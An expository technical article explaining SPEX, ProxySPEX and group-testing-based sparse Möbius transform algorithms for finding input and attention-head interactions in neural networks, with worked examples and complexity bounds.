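# Finding interacting features and attention heads in neural networks with designed masks: SPEX, ProxySPEX and related group-testing methods

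## Masked inputs, interactions and the cost of testing every combination

SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) and its successor ProxySPEX are algorithms for finding interactions in neural networks. An interaction is a combination of inputs, or of internal components, whose joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. A group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced SPEX in Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) and ProxySPEX a few months later in Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025). The networks studied are mostly large language models, but the algorithms also work on image models and on the components inside a network.

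The starting point is ablation, which means removing something and measuring what changes. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that can be removed: pieces of the input, examples from the training data, and components of the model. Each removal requires running the model again, or retraining it if training data is removed, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from as few removals as possible. Removing parts one at a time takes relatively few runs but misses every effect that takes two or more parts to produce, and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

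### From a model to a single number

Suppose an input has n parts, numbered 1 to n. A mask specifies which parts to keep, and S denotes the set of kept parts. In the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original", the mask S = {1, 2, 5, 6} keeps "The sequel" and "the original" and replaces the other two words with placeholders. The value function f(S) is the single number that researchers record from the model when only the parts in S remain, and each computation of f(S) is one model evaluation.

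Here S always means the set of inputs that are kept. The literature is inconsistent about this. One paragraph of *SPEX* uses S for the removed words, while the formulas that follow use it for the kept words. Swapping the two flips the sign of some of the coefficients defined below and changes others altogether.

What counts as a part depends on the task. For film reviews, each part is a word, and for questions about several encyclopaedia articles, each part is a sentence. In both cases, a placeholder token replaces whatever the mask leaves out. For a picture, Kang and colleagues cut the image into a grid of 6 by 8 patches and blurred the patches outside S. Attention heads are the units in a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. Butler and colleagues took three layers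 at a time, which gives n = 96. They set the output of every head outside S to zero and scaled up the remaining output in each layer to compensate. Their f(S) was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history, so it could only change in steps of 1/120.

For a classifier, f(S) can simply be the logit of "positive", the raw score the model computes for that class before converting scores to probabilities. Generated text is harder because it must first be turned into a number. The usual solution is to hold the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains under each mask. Suppose the model, given the whole input, answered "A dog playing with a basketball." For each mask, one computes the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and averages the logarithms. The result is the negative log-perplexity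 of the original answer, which is close to zero when the answer is still highly probable and drops as it becomes less so. A model that gives an equally good answer in different words will therefore score badly. Kang and colleagues mention alternatives, such as comparing the meanings of the original and new answers, but use log-perplexity.

Masking also requires choosing what replaces the missing parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the value function as the prediction when the model observes only the features in S, which can be interpreted in many ways. One common interpretation fills the gaps with values from reference inputs and averages the predictions. The paper says this choice is often the most consequential one in methods of this family. The choice mattered little in a test in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) on CLIP, a model that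 matches images with captions. Deleting words, blocking attention to them and substituting other tokens gave scores for recognising interactions that differed by at most 0.05, though this was only one kind of test on one kind of model. In general, an interaction depends on both the model and the method of removal, since blurring an image patch, for example, keeps colour information that blanking it removes.

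### Two words, four masks

The simplest interaction is a product. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) uses 3·x₁·x₂ as its standard example. How much the output responds to x₁ depends on the value of x₂, and vice versa. If x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 (removed) or 1 (kept), the function equals 3 when both are kept and 0 otherwise.

Such interactions are common in language. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of the language model BERT trained to judge sentiment. The whole sentence scored +0.98, but without "never" it scored −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each lowered the score on their own, but together they raised it strongly.

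Suppose, as a made-up example, that the input is just "never" and "fails", and that the four possible masks give f(none) = 0, f(never) = −2, f(fails) = −2 and f(both) = 3. If the words did not interact, f(both) would be −4. There are two standard ways to write down the surplus.

The AND coefficient a(T), which the literature calls the Möbius coefficient, is the amount added to the output only when S contains every part of T. It and its inverse are

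a(T) = Σ over S ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · f(S)

f(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of a(T)

where |T| is the number of parts in T, also called the order of the interaction. For the pair, a = 3 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 7. The inverse is easy to read: the output on any mask is the sum of the coefficients whose parts are all present. So 3 = −2 − 2 + 7. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) applies the same reconstruction to language models, with an additional family of OR terms that switch on when at least one part of the set is present.

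The parity coefficient F(T), or Fourier coefficient, is the weight of a term that is positive when S contains an even number of T's parts and negative when it contains an odd number:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ over all S of (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S)

f(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

For the pair, F = (0 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75.

| Set | f | AND coefficient | Parity coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
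| "never" | −2 | −2 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | −2 | −2 | −0.75 |
| both | 3 | 7 | 1.75 |

Each column fully specifies the function. The sign of a parity coefficient can be counterintuitive. The coefficient of −0.75 for "never" means that keeping the word *raises* the output, averaged over the presence and absence of "fails", because the term is positive when "never" is present.

SPEX searches for parity coefficients and translates the result afterwards because parity coefficients, though harder to read than AND coefficients, are less sensitive to noise. An AND coefficient on five parts is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 evaluations, so if the evaluations have independent errors of a given size, the coefficient's error is √32, or nearly six, times as large. A parity coefficient is an average, and averaging shrinks errors. Kang and colleagues make the same point geometrically, noting that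 the parity functions are orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of equal length) and that small disturbances in f stay small in F. They say that their earlier algorithm, which used AND coefficients, failed in practice because it lacked this property.

### Translating between the scores

Mathematicians knew of these translations long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, 2000) treats AND coefficients and several kinds of interaction score as different descriptions of one object, and Grabisch's *Bases and transforms of set functions* adds the parity functions. Four translations matter most here. Two of them give scores for single parts, using values from cooperative game theory, where players share a joint profit. The Banzhaf value of part i is the average change in f when i joins a random selection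 of the other parts. The Shapley value is the average change in f when i joins, if the parts arrive one at a time in random order.

- Banzhaf value of i: −2·F({i})
- Shapley value of i: −2 · Σ of F(T)/|T|, over all T that contain i and have an odd number of parts
- AND coefficient: a(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ of F(R), over all R that contain T
- Banzhaf interaction of T: (−2)^|T| · F(T)

For a pair of inputs, the Banzhaf interaction is f(both) − f(one) − f(other) + f(neither), averaged over all the ways of keeping or removing the other inputs. The example has no other inputs, so the interaction equals the AND coefficient, (−2)² · 1.75 = 7.

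For implementation, the derivations in the SPEX appendix are a more reliable source of these formulas than the summary tables. The table in Butler and colleagues gives the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(T), which is correct only for single parts. For the pair, it would give −3.5, which has the wrong size and sign. The short table in Kang and colleagues omits the factor −2 from the Shapley value, although their derivation includes it.

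### What one score per word leaves out

In the example, "never" and "fails" each have a Shapley value of +1.5. Adding "never" first changes the output by −2, and adding it after "fails" changes the output by 3 − (−2) = 5, so the average is 1.5. By symmetry, "fails" has the same value. A reader who sees only the Shapley values would conclude that both words are positive, even though each lowers the output when it appears without the other. Kang and colleagues describe the same outcome for the real sentence, where methods that score words individually assign positive sentiment to both.

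In terms of AND coefficients, the Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the members of its set, so here it is −2 + 7/2 = 1.5. (The Banzhaf value gives each member a share of 1/2^(|T|−1), which is the same for pairs and smaller for larger sets.) The split can lose important information, because the score doesn't show how much of the value a member adds alone and how much depends on other members. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) studies which roles within a search agent, a language model that looks up information to answer questions, account for its gains from reinforcement learning. Four roles give only 16 combinations, so the study could measure them all. For Llama-3.2-3B, switching only the reasoning role to the newly trained version raised accuracy by 0.1 points. That role's Shapley value was 10.3, of which 5.7 points came from its shares in pairs and 4.5 from its shares in larger sets.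 For Qwen2.5-3B, switching the role alone gained 18.8 points and its Shapley value was 20.6, so the single score was a fair description.

Three methods of this single-feature kind come up again and again as the standard of comparison.

SHAP estimates Shapley values. Computing them exactly takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with n, as *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (2024) notes. The popular version, KernelSHAP, uses a random sample of masks instead. It fits a weighted sum of the parts to the outputs, counting most heavily the masks that remove very few parts or nearly all of them. The scores add up to the difference between the output with every part present and the output with every part removed, here 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

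LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a weighted sum. It gives more weight to masks closer to the full input, because it is meant to describe how the model behaves near the actual input.

LASSO is a general regression technique that LIME uses internally. It finds coefficients that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute sizes. The penalty pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of candidates with nonzero coefficients. If the only candidates are single parts, the list contains no interactions, however many masks one uses. LASSO can include interactions if one adds a candidate for every pair or triple, provided that the full list of candidates fits in the computer's memory.

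To compare such methods one needs a measure of how much they miss. All of them yield a surrogate f̂, a simple function that stands in for the model on masked inputs, and its faithfulness is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(S) − f̂(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

where both sums run over all masks and f̄ is the average output. R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always predicts the average. (Kang and colleagues leave out f̄ in their 2024 paper, which comes to the same thing if the average is zero.) Since nobody can run through all the masks of a long input, researchers estimate R² on random ones: Kang and colleagues used 10,000 per input for SPEX, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000 for ProxySPEX.

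Parity coefficients make R² easy to calculate because their squares, excluding the one for the empty set, add up to the variance of f. In the example, that is 0.5625 + 0.5625 + 3.0625 = 4.1875. The best surrogate without an interaction keeps the first two terms and reaches an R² of 0.27. It predicts −0.25 for each word alone, where the true value is −2. Shapley values do even worse when used as a surrogate by adding up the scores of the words present. They predict +1.5 for each word alone and give an R² of −0.46, which is worse than always predicting the average. This comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, because its scores only have to add up to the right total, not predict the output when some of the words are masked.

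Random masks of a long input nearly all remove about half of it. With 100 words, only about four masks in 100,000 keep 70 or more. A high R² on these masks therefore shows that the surrogate predicts the model well when about half the words are missing, which is rare in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence that the surrogate is accurate when only one or two words are missing.

### The number of combinations

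With two words, it was easy to evaluate all four masks. An input with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, about 75 million sets of five, and 2¹⁰⁰ masks, a 31-digit number.

For their runs on attention heads, Butler and colleagues report about 1.7 seconds per evaluation on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, evaluating each of the 4,950 pairs once would take a little over two hours, and evaluating each set of five once would take about four years. Evaluating all the masks would take roughly 7 × 10²² years. The complete calculation is practical only up to about 20 parts, which require about a million masks. Kang and colleagues kept to inputs of about that size when they wanted every AND coefficient.

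If f is an arbitrary function, we have to test every mask. Its value on one mask implies nothing about its value on another, so any mask we skip could be the only one that matters.

The number of candidate interactions is a second obstacle, besides the number of model runs. Methods that score interactions up to some order, such as Faith-Shap, an extension of the Shapley value to sets, usually estimate the scores from a sample of masks, so they do not have to run the model on every combination. But they do have to list every combination up to that order as a candidate, and 100 parts yield about 79 million candidates up to order five. Kang and colleagues put the limit of existing methods of this sort at about 20 features, while a film review can easily run to several hundred words. A usable method therefore has to reduce both the number of model runs and the search through the candidates.

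This looks possible if f is sparse, meaning that a few coefficients describe it well and the rest are negligible, and low-order, meaning that the large coefficients belong to small sets. Both are empirical claims about trained networks, and the evidence for them comes mostly from cases where the input is small enough, or the surrogate good enough, to check them.

A claim that a function is sparse must specify the basis, because converting between the AND and parity bases can multiply the number of coefficients. One AND coefficient on five parts becomes 32 parity coefficients, one for every subset of the five, and one parity coefficient on five parts becomes up to 32 AND coefficients. For pairs, the factor is only four. Conversion never creates a coefficient of higher order than those already present, so a function with only low-order coefficients in one basis also has only low-order coefficients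 in the other, and if it is sparse in one, it is still fairly sparse in the other. With interactions among 20 parts, the factor would be about a million, and a function could be sparse in one basis but have too many coefficients to be practical in the other.

Assuming that a function is low-order or that it is sparse is not enough alone. A function of 100 parts with interactions among at most five may still have 79 million coefficients to measure, and the few nonzero coefficients of a sparse function may be anywhere among 2¹⁰⁰ sets. Combining the assumptions can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. If exactly one set of five matters, 27 error-free yes-or-no answers are enough in principle to identify it among the 75 million possible sets, because they can distinguish 134 million cases. The difficulty is finding masks whose outputs provide such answers.

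## Group testing and the sparse Möbius transform

The design of such masks draws on group testing, which began in public health. During the Second World War, the United States screened army recruits for syphilis by testing each man's blood separately. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group with one test, while after a positive result the laboratory tests each man individually.

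With groups of g men and an infection rate of p, the expected number of tests per man is

1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g

The first term is each man's share of the pooled test, and the rest is the probability that his group is positive and he needs a second test. If 1% are infected, groups of 11 are best and save 80% of the tests. At 15%, the best groups have three members and save 28%, and at 30% the saving is 1%. Dorfman names two conditions for pooling to be worthwhile: the defect must be rare, and testing a group must be cheaper than testing its members separately. For masking, the first condition means that few interactions matter. The second is easily met, because one model evaluation takes about the same amount of compute whether the mask removes one part or fifty.

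Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, distinguish adaptive testing, where each pool can depend on earlier results, from non-adaptive testing, where the laboratory fixes all pools in advance and can run them in parallel. Dorfman's scheme is adaptive because the retests depend on the first round. In a non-adaptive design, each item's code is the list of pools that contain it. A pool is positive if it contains at least one special item, so the positive pools are those listed in at least one special item's code. Decoding means finding the few items whose codes together give that set of pools.

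Finding t special items among n takes at least log₂ of the number of possible sets, by the same count that gave 27 answers for five parts among 100. For small t, this minimum grows roughly like t log n. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues rely on theorems that a number of pools proportional to t log n (or to n, if that is smaller) is also enough, if we accept a small probability of error that vanishes as n grows. For five items among 100, t log₂ n is about 33, and doubling n adds five.

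### From blood samples to masks

In masking, the removed parts form the pool. An AND coefficient contributes to the output only when the mask removes none of its members. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that a set T lies inside the set of kept parts S exactly when T shares no member with the removed parts, which is the condition for a negative pool. Parity terms never drop out when parts are removed and only change sign.

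If a function has only one nonzero AND coefficient, finding its set is exactly Dorfman's problem. Every output is either the coefficient itself, when the pool has missed the set, or 0, when it has hit it. Suppose there are six parts and the set is known to have one member. Kang and colleagues give a design with three pools, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 5}:

| The member is | Remove 1, 2, 3, 4 | Remove 1, 2, 5, 6 | Remove 1, 3, 5 |
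|---|---|---|---|
| part 1 | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes |
| part 2 | vanishes | vanishes | stays |
| part 3 | vanishes | stays | vanishes |
| part 4 | vanishes | stays | stays |
| part 5 | stays | vanishes | vanishes |
| part 6 | stays | vanishes | stays |

The first two pools narrow the search to a pair of neighbouring parts, and the third picks one of the two. Removing the parts one by one would take six evaluations instead of three. But this design can identify only single parts. If the set is {3, 5}, the coefficient vanishes under all three pools, just as it would for part 1. Larger sets need more pools, chosen so that different sets rarely give the same results. Kang and colleagues decode these results by using linear programming to look for the smallest set of parts that agrees with all of them.

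Kang and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues (2014) with first using group testing to select features, through a group-testing matrix in their algorithm. Jia and colleagues (2019) connected group testing with Shapley values for data valuation, which scores training examples by their contribution to a model.

### Sorting coefficients into bins

A real model has many nonzero coefficients, and each output is the sum of those the mask leaves in. Dorfman briefly considered a similar case, in which chemical samples are pooled and the pool's impurity is the average of theirs. One such measurement isn't enough to identify which items contributed to it. Kang and colleagues' sparse Möbius transform (SMT) algorithm solves this by evaluating masks in planned sets and combining the outputs into sums over smaller groups of coefficients, called bins.

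Their example is the review "Her acting never fails to impress", simplified so that only its four largest AND coefficients remain. The values used here are invented but give the same pattern of bins as in their example: −2 for "never", −2 for "fails", 7 for the two together, and −1 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. The algorithm must find these coefficients using only mask evaluations.

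It first picks two words, say "never" and "fails", keeps the other four, and evaluates all four ways of keeping or removing the two. The outputs are 0 with neither word, −2 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 2 with both. It then applies the formula for AND coefficients to these four numbers, as if the two words were the whole input. For the pair, this gives 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 6.

The result is not an AND coefficient of the full sentence. It is the sum of all the coefficients whose sets contain both "never" and "fails", whatever else they contain, here 7 − 1. Every coefficient falls into exactly one of four bins, according to which of the two varied words its set contains. A second set of masks varies "Her" and "impress" instead and sorts the same coefficients differently:

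| Varied words | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never", "fails" | 0 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| "Her", "impress" | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Some bins are empty. Others are singletons, which contain one nonzero coefficient, so their sum is that coefficient's value. The bin with sum 6 contains two nonzero coefficients, and the bin with sum 3 contains three. The sums alone are not enough to determine how many nonzero coefficients a bin contains, and even for a singleton they reveal only part of the set that the coefficient corresponds to.

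To find out, the algorithm repeats each set of masks with one more part removed throughout. If U is the original sum in a bin and U_i is the sum with part i also removed, it computes the ratio

y_i = 1 − U_i / U

For a singleton, removing a member reduces the sum to 0, so y_i = 1, and removing any other part leaves the sum unchanged, so y_i = 0. The ratios equal to 1 therefore identify the members. In the bin with sum −1, the ratios are 1 for "never", "fails" and "impress" and 0 for the other three words, so the coefficient belongs to those three words together. In the bin with sum 6, removing "impress" changes the sum to 7, so the ratio is −1/6. A ratio other than 0 or 1 means that the bin contains more than one coefficient.

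Peeling resolves the bins that hold more than one coefficient. The algorithm has already found the coefficient of −1 and its members, so it can compute which bin that coefficient occupies in the first set of masks. It subtracts −1 from that bin's value of 6, which leaves 7, and corrects the repeated measurements in the same way, except those where one of the coefficient's members was missing. Repeating the ratio test then shows that the bin is a singleton, whose one coefficient has the members "never" and "fails". The other two coefficients were singletons from the start, so all four are resolved.

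The two sets contain eight masks, of which seven are different because both sets include the full sentence. These masks are enough only if someone already knows which bins are singletons and what they contain. With the ratio tests, Kang and colleagues count 8 × 7 = 56 evaluations, hardly fewer than the 64 possible masks. With the words chosen here, only 29 of the 56 are different, and one can reuse stored outputs for the rest. The method becomes useful for longer inputs, because each added part doubles the number of possible masks but adds only one ratio test per bin.

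Peeling comes from coding theory, where it decodes fountain codes, which rebuild a message from sums of its pieces. The proof for SMT uses three sets of masks, each with a number of bins proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients, K. If each set has K bins and the coefficients fall into them at random, a coefficient is alone in its bin with probability about 37%. Over three independent sets, about 75% of the coefficients are alone at least once, and subtracting these leaves more coefficients alone in their bins, so peeling can continue.

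### Pools for small interactions

Varying a few individual parts spreads the coefficients evenly across bins only if a typical interaction contains about half of all the parts. If interactions are small, many of their coefficients fall in the same bin. For example, varying seven of 100 parts creates 128 bins, but 69% of all sets of five parts contain none of those seven, so their coefficients all land in one bin.

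Kang and colleagues therefore vary pools instead of single parts. Each bit of the mask pattern switches a whole pool on or off, and a part stays only if every pool containing it is on. A coefficient's bin then depends on which pools its set touches. The pools should be sized so that a typical set has a one-half chance of touching each one, which for sets of five among 100 parts means about 13 parts per pool. An efficient group-testing design has this property because a yes-or-no test is most informative when both answers are equally likely. The proof relies on known designs that come close to the theoretical minimum number of tests. Because they come so close, the results of most of their tests must behave like independent coin tosses, which distribute coefficients evenly over bins.

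Group testing also shortens the ratio test. The algorithm removes pools of parts instead of each of the n parts in turn, and decodes the members of the interaction from the pattern of zeros and ones. The number of pools is proportional to t log n, where t is the largest interaction order.

Erginbas and colleagues show that random masks, though simpler, fit the AND basis badly. If set B has d parts and set A has all but one of them, their AND terms differ only on masks that keep all of A and remove the extra part. When each part is kept with probability p, such a mask has probability p^(d−1)·(1 − p). The standard theory of recovering sparse signals requires terms that overlap little, which here lowers p to about 0.16. For d = 5, only one mask in about 1,800 then separates A from B, and the number of masks needed to find one grows exponentially with d. With p = 1/2, one mask in 32 would separate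 them, which is practical for small d but outside what the standard theory guarantees.

### The two theorems

Kang and colleagues prove that SMT recovers every coefficient exactly under either of two sets of assumptions. The notation O(Kn) means at most a constant times Kn when K and n are large.

| | Any order | Order at most t |
|---|---|---|
| Where the K interactions are | random among all 2ⁿ sets | random among sets of at most t parts |
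| How K may grow | up to about 2^(n/3) | as a power of n |
| How t may grow | no limit | about as fast as n^0.409 |
| Model evaluations | O(Kn) | O(Kt log n) |
| Computing time | O(Kn²) | K times a power of n |
| Noise | none | none, or Gaussian noise in the bins |

In both cases, the probability of failure is at most a constant divided by K. For 100 interactions of order at most five among 1,000 parts, Kn is 100,000 and Kt log₂ n is about 5,000, ignoring the unknown constants. All masks are fixed in advance, so enough processors could evaluate them in parallel.

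The first theorem assumes that interactions are drawn at random from all subsets of the parts, which is unrealistic for text. With 100 parts, such an interaction would have about 50 members, whereas the interactions that people look for in text usually have two or three. Kang and colleagues chose this assumption to study how difficult the problem is in principle. The second theorem is much closer to the intended use, but it still assumes that the locations of the interactions are independent of each other.

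Interactions in language are not independent, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because words with a strong pair interaction are likely to appear together in important triples too. They argue that correlations are extra information that a more specialised algorithm could exploit. This is plausible, but it does not show that SMT can handle correlations, and SMT has more difficulty separating overlapping sets. If each pool contains each of 100 parts with a probability of 13%, and each set of masks uses seven pools, two sets of five parts with no common member share a bin less than 1% of the time. A set of four and a set of five that contains it share a bin 58% of the time, because only a pool that includes the extra part and none of the other four can separate them. In about one case in five, they share a bin in all three sets of masks, so peeling can never separate them. Erginbas and colleagues,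 who include several of the same researchers, later called the independence assumption restrictive and pointed out that the guarantees hold only in the limit of large n. They developed adaptive algorithms that do not need the independence assumption.

A second problem is that the ratio test accepts only exact values of 0 and 1, whereas a trained network has many small coefficients that slightly disturb every bin. The noisy version of the theorem models these disturbances as independent Gaussian errors of constant size and assumes that all the nonzero coefficients have the same magnitude. The decoder treats a bin sum as still present if it is above a threshold and as vanished if it is below. Noise causes occasional wrong answers, which suitable group-testing designs tolerate. Additional pools check whether the bin contains just one coefficient. Kang and colleagues say that only the theory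 requires equal magnitudes and that a minimum magnitude is enough in practice.

The Gaussian assumption is harder to defend. A small nonzero coefficient in the model contributes the same amount to every repeated measurement that leaves its members unmasked, so the errors are not independent. The theorem also assumes that noise enters at the bins, after the outputs have been combined, so it leaves out the growth of errors in the AND basis that later led to SPEX.

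Coefficients can also cancel. Suppose a bin contains 2 for {1}, −2 for {2} and 2 for {2, 3}, which sum to 2. Removing part 1 or part 3 reduces the sum to 0, and removing part 2 leaves it at 2, so the ratio test reports a single coefficient of 2 on {1, 3}, which doesn't exist. Erginbas and colleagues rule out such cases for their own algorithms by assuming that no group of nonzero coefficients adds up to zero, and note that values drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy this with probability 1. Exact cancellation is more likely when the value function changes in equal steps, as accuracy on 120 questions does.

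### Simulations

Kang and colleagues first ran simulations that follow the assumptions of the theorems. They placed K = 100 coefficients at random, drew their values between −1 and 1, and counted how often SMT recovered the function exactly. With unrestricted order, SMT achieved perfect recovery for inputs of up to 1,000 parts, and the number of evaluations grew in proportion to n, as predicted. For n = 1,000, it needed 10⁻²⁹⁴ percent of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible masks, which is on the order of 100,000 evaluations. At the 1.7 seconds per evaluation that Butler and colleagues report for attention heads, this would take about two days on one processor.

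For low-order interactions, the number of evaluations at which recovery began to succeed hardly depended on n, which fits the logarithm in the theorem. But SMT did not consistently recover the function without error, even with more evaluations. Kang and colleagues suggest that 1,000 parts may be too few for the asymptotic theory of group testing to apply. Since real models resemble the low-order case, and 1,000 parts is already a long input, the exact recovery in the second theorem remains mostly a theoretical result.

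The noisy simulation used n = 500 parts, K = 500 coefficients and 1,000 pools per bin, and measured R² for several values of t as the noise varied. Removing each part separately would have taken only 500 tests per bin, so the simulation tests whether the decoder tolerates noise but provides no evidence of the reduction from n to t log n tests. It also needs at least 500,000 evaluations, because each coefficient has to be alone in some bin when the algorithm finds it, which requires at least 500 bins of 1,000 pools each.

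The constants hidden in the O notation account for much of this. One bound in the appendix, which the proof uses for simplicity, multiplies t log n by more than 12 even when every answer is correct. For interactions of order five among 500 parts, that bound is several hundred pools.

Kang and colleagues found SMT clearly faster than SHAP-IQ, which samples masks, and a LASSO regression. Both of those methods estimate interaction scores up to order five and have to handle every candidate set, and only SMT remained practical beyond about 100 parts. The test functions had ten coefficients, all of order exactly five because of a limitation in the SHAP-IQ code.

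### Three small models

Kang and colleagues also tried SMT on three trained models: boosted decision trees that diagnose breast cancer from 30 measurements, a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of 17- to 38-word film reviews, and a related model that answers multiple-choice questions about 15-sentence passages. They plotted R² against the number of terms in the surrogate and compared SMT with Shapley values, Banzhaf values and Faith-Banzhaf indices. Faith-Banzhaf indices are the single-part scores that give the highest possible R².

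On the breast-cancer and sentiment models, SMT's surrogates were more faithful than the others with the same number of terms, and up to twice as faithful as those from Shapley and Banzhaf values. On the multiple-choice model, they were little better than those from the Faith-Banzhaf indices. Kang and colleagues say this is likely because a single sentence usually contains the whole answer, so there are few interactions between sentences to find.

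The comparison with Shapley and Banzhaf values is somewhat uneven. SMT supplied a list of sets, and a LASSO regression on random masks then refitted their coefficients. The Shapley and Banzhaf surrogates used the largest scores without refitting. The Faith-Banzhaf indices also came from a penalised regression, so the gain over them on the first two models is better evidence that the interactions themselves matter.

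These plots show the number of terms in the surrogate, not the number of model evaluations needed to find them. Each 15-sentence passage has only 32,768 masks, few enough to evaluate every one.

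## Choosing masks one round at a time

In February 2026, Erginbas and colleagues published adaptive algorithms that choose masks based on earlier outputs and do not rely on SMT's independence assumption. In the formulas below, s is the number of nonzero AND coefficients and d is the largest order among them (K and t in the account of SMT).

### Splitting a sum into bins

A mask that removes a pool leaves only the AND coefficients whose sets contain no members of the pool. Subtracting the masked output from the full output therefore gives the sum of the coefficients whose sets contain at least one member. One extra evaluation thus splits the coefficients into two bins and gives the sum of each.

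The review "Her acting never fails to impress" has the same invented coefficients as before, which are −2 for "never", −2 for "fails", 7 for the two together and −1 for "never", "fails" and "impress". The full output is 2. Removing pool A, which contains "Her", "acting" and "never", gives −2. The coefficients of sets with no words in A therefore add up to −2, and those of sets with at least one word in A add up to 2 − (−2) = 4.

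A second pool, B, with "to" and "impress", makes four bins. Let V₀₀ be the sum of the coefficients that touch neither pool, V₁₀ those that touch only A, V₀₁ only B, and V₁₁ both. Four masks give four equations:

remove A and B: V₀₀ = −2

remove A: V₀₀ + V₀₁ = −2

remove B: V₀₀ + V₁₀ = 3

remove nothing: V₀₀ + V₀₁ + V₁₀ + V₁₁ = 2

Solving them from the top gives V₀₀ = −2, V₀₁ = 0, V₁₀ = 5 and V₁₁ = −1. The algorithm treats the bin with sum 0 as empty and never splits it again. Twenty pools could create about a million bins, but each nonzero coefficient lies in only one of them, so pruning leaves at most s bins at any stage.

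### Breadth first, with a disjunct matrix

The partially adaptive algorithm, PASMT, works through a fixed list of pools. In each round, it splits every remaining bin with the next pool on the list. This takes one evaluation per bin, and the evaluations in a round can all run in parallel. Because the bins share the same pools, the equations keep the triangular form of the example, so the algorithm can solve them one after another. Earlier outputs affect only which bins are still worth splitting.

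At the end, each surviving bin must contain a single coefficient, and the record of touched pools must identify that coefficient's set. A d-disjunct matrix guarantees both. The matrix is a table of which parts belong to which pools. In effect, *Efficient Decoding Schemes for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) defines it as d-disjunct if, for any part and any d others, some pool contains that part and none of the others. The three pools for six parts described earlier don't meet this condition even for d = 1, because part 1 is in all three, so no pool contains part 2 without part 1.

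With a disjunct matrix, the decoder only has to cross out every part that appears in an untouched pool, since a member of the set would have touched that pool. The parts that remain are the set, because every non-member appears in at least one pool that contains no members and is therefore untouched.

The guarantee requires many pools. *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) gives a proof that a number proportional to d² log(n/d) is enough and notes that the known lower bounds are almost as high. Shangguan and Ge (2015), in *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices*, show that a d-disjunct design with fewer pools than parts must have at least about 0.86·d² pools. For interactions of five parts, this minimum is 22 pools, so it does not rule out using fewer pools than parts on an input of 100 parts. For interactions of 20 parts, the minimum is 346, so a design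 for 300 parts needs at least as many pools as giving each part its own.

PASMT needs O(d² log n) rounds, whatever the number of interactions, and O(sd² log n) evaluations in total.

### Depth first, one coefficient at a time

The fully adaptive algorithm, FASMT, saves a factor of about d by choosing a new pool for each bin. It chooses pools using Hwang's 1972 procedure for finding up to d special items. The procedure divides the parts into d groups and tests each group. If a group contains a member, the procedure halves the group repeatedly to find one, then tests the rest of the group again. Finding one set takes O(d log(n/d)) tests.

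When bins use different pools, their equations no longer match. FASMT therefore processes one bin at a time, always taking the sets that avoid the newest pool first. When it reaches a bin, it has already found every coefficient in the earlier bins and can subtract them from the output. Coefficients in later bins cannot interfere, because each involves at least one pool that the current mask removes.

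For the example, suppose that no interaction has more than three words, so the groups are "Her acting", "never fails" and "to impress":

| Words kept | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 2 | all coefficients add up to 2 |
| never, fails, to, impress | 2 | no set contains "Her" or "acting" |
| to, impress | 0 | every set contains "never" or "fails" |
| fails, to, impress | −2 | sets without "never" add up to −2, sets with it to 4 |
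| fails | −2 | "fails" alone has −2 |
| never, to, impress | −2 | sets with "never" but not "fails" add up to −2, sets with both to 6 |
| never | −2 | "never" alone has −2 |
| never, fails | 3 | subtracting −2 and −2 leaves 7 for the pair |
| never, fails, impress | 2 | subtracting −2, −2 and 7 leaves −1 for all three |

These are nine different masks, compared with 29 for the non-adaptive design on the same sentence. In general, at most s bins survive at each depth and there are O(d log(n/d)) depths, so the total is O(sd log(n/d)) evaluations.

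### How few evaluations are possible

Erginbas and colleagues prove a lower bound by counting. There are at least (n/d)^d sets of at most d parts, so specifying s of them, each with a whole-number coefficient between 1 and s, takes at least sd log₂(n/d) bits. Each output is a whole number between 0 and s² and provides at most 2 log₂ s + 1 bits. A deterministic algorithm that handles every such function therefore needs, in the worst case, at least

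sd log₂(n/d) / (2 log₂ s + 1)

evaluations. They call FASMT near-optimal because its evaluation count exceeds this bound by at most a factor proportional to log s. That factor is not small in practice. For 100 interactions of order at most five among 1,000 parts, the bound is about 270 evaluations, while sd log₂(n/d) is about 3,800 before any constant.

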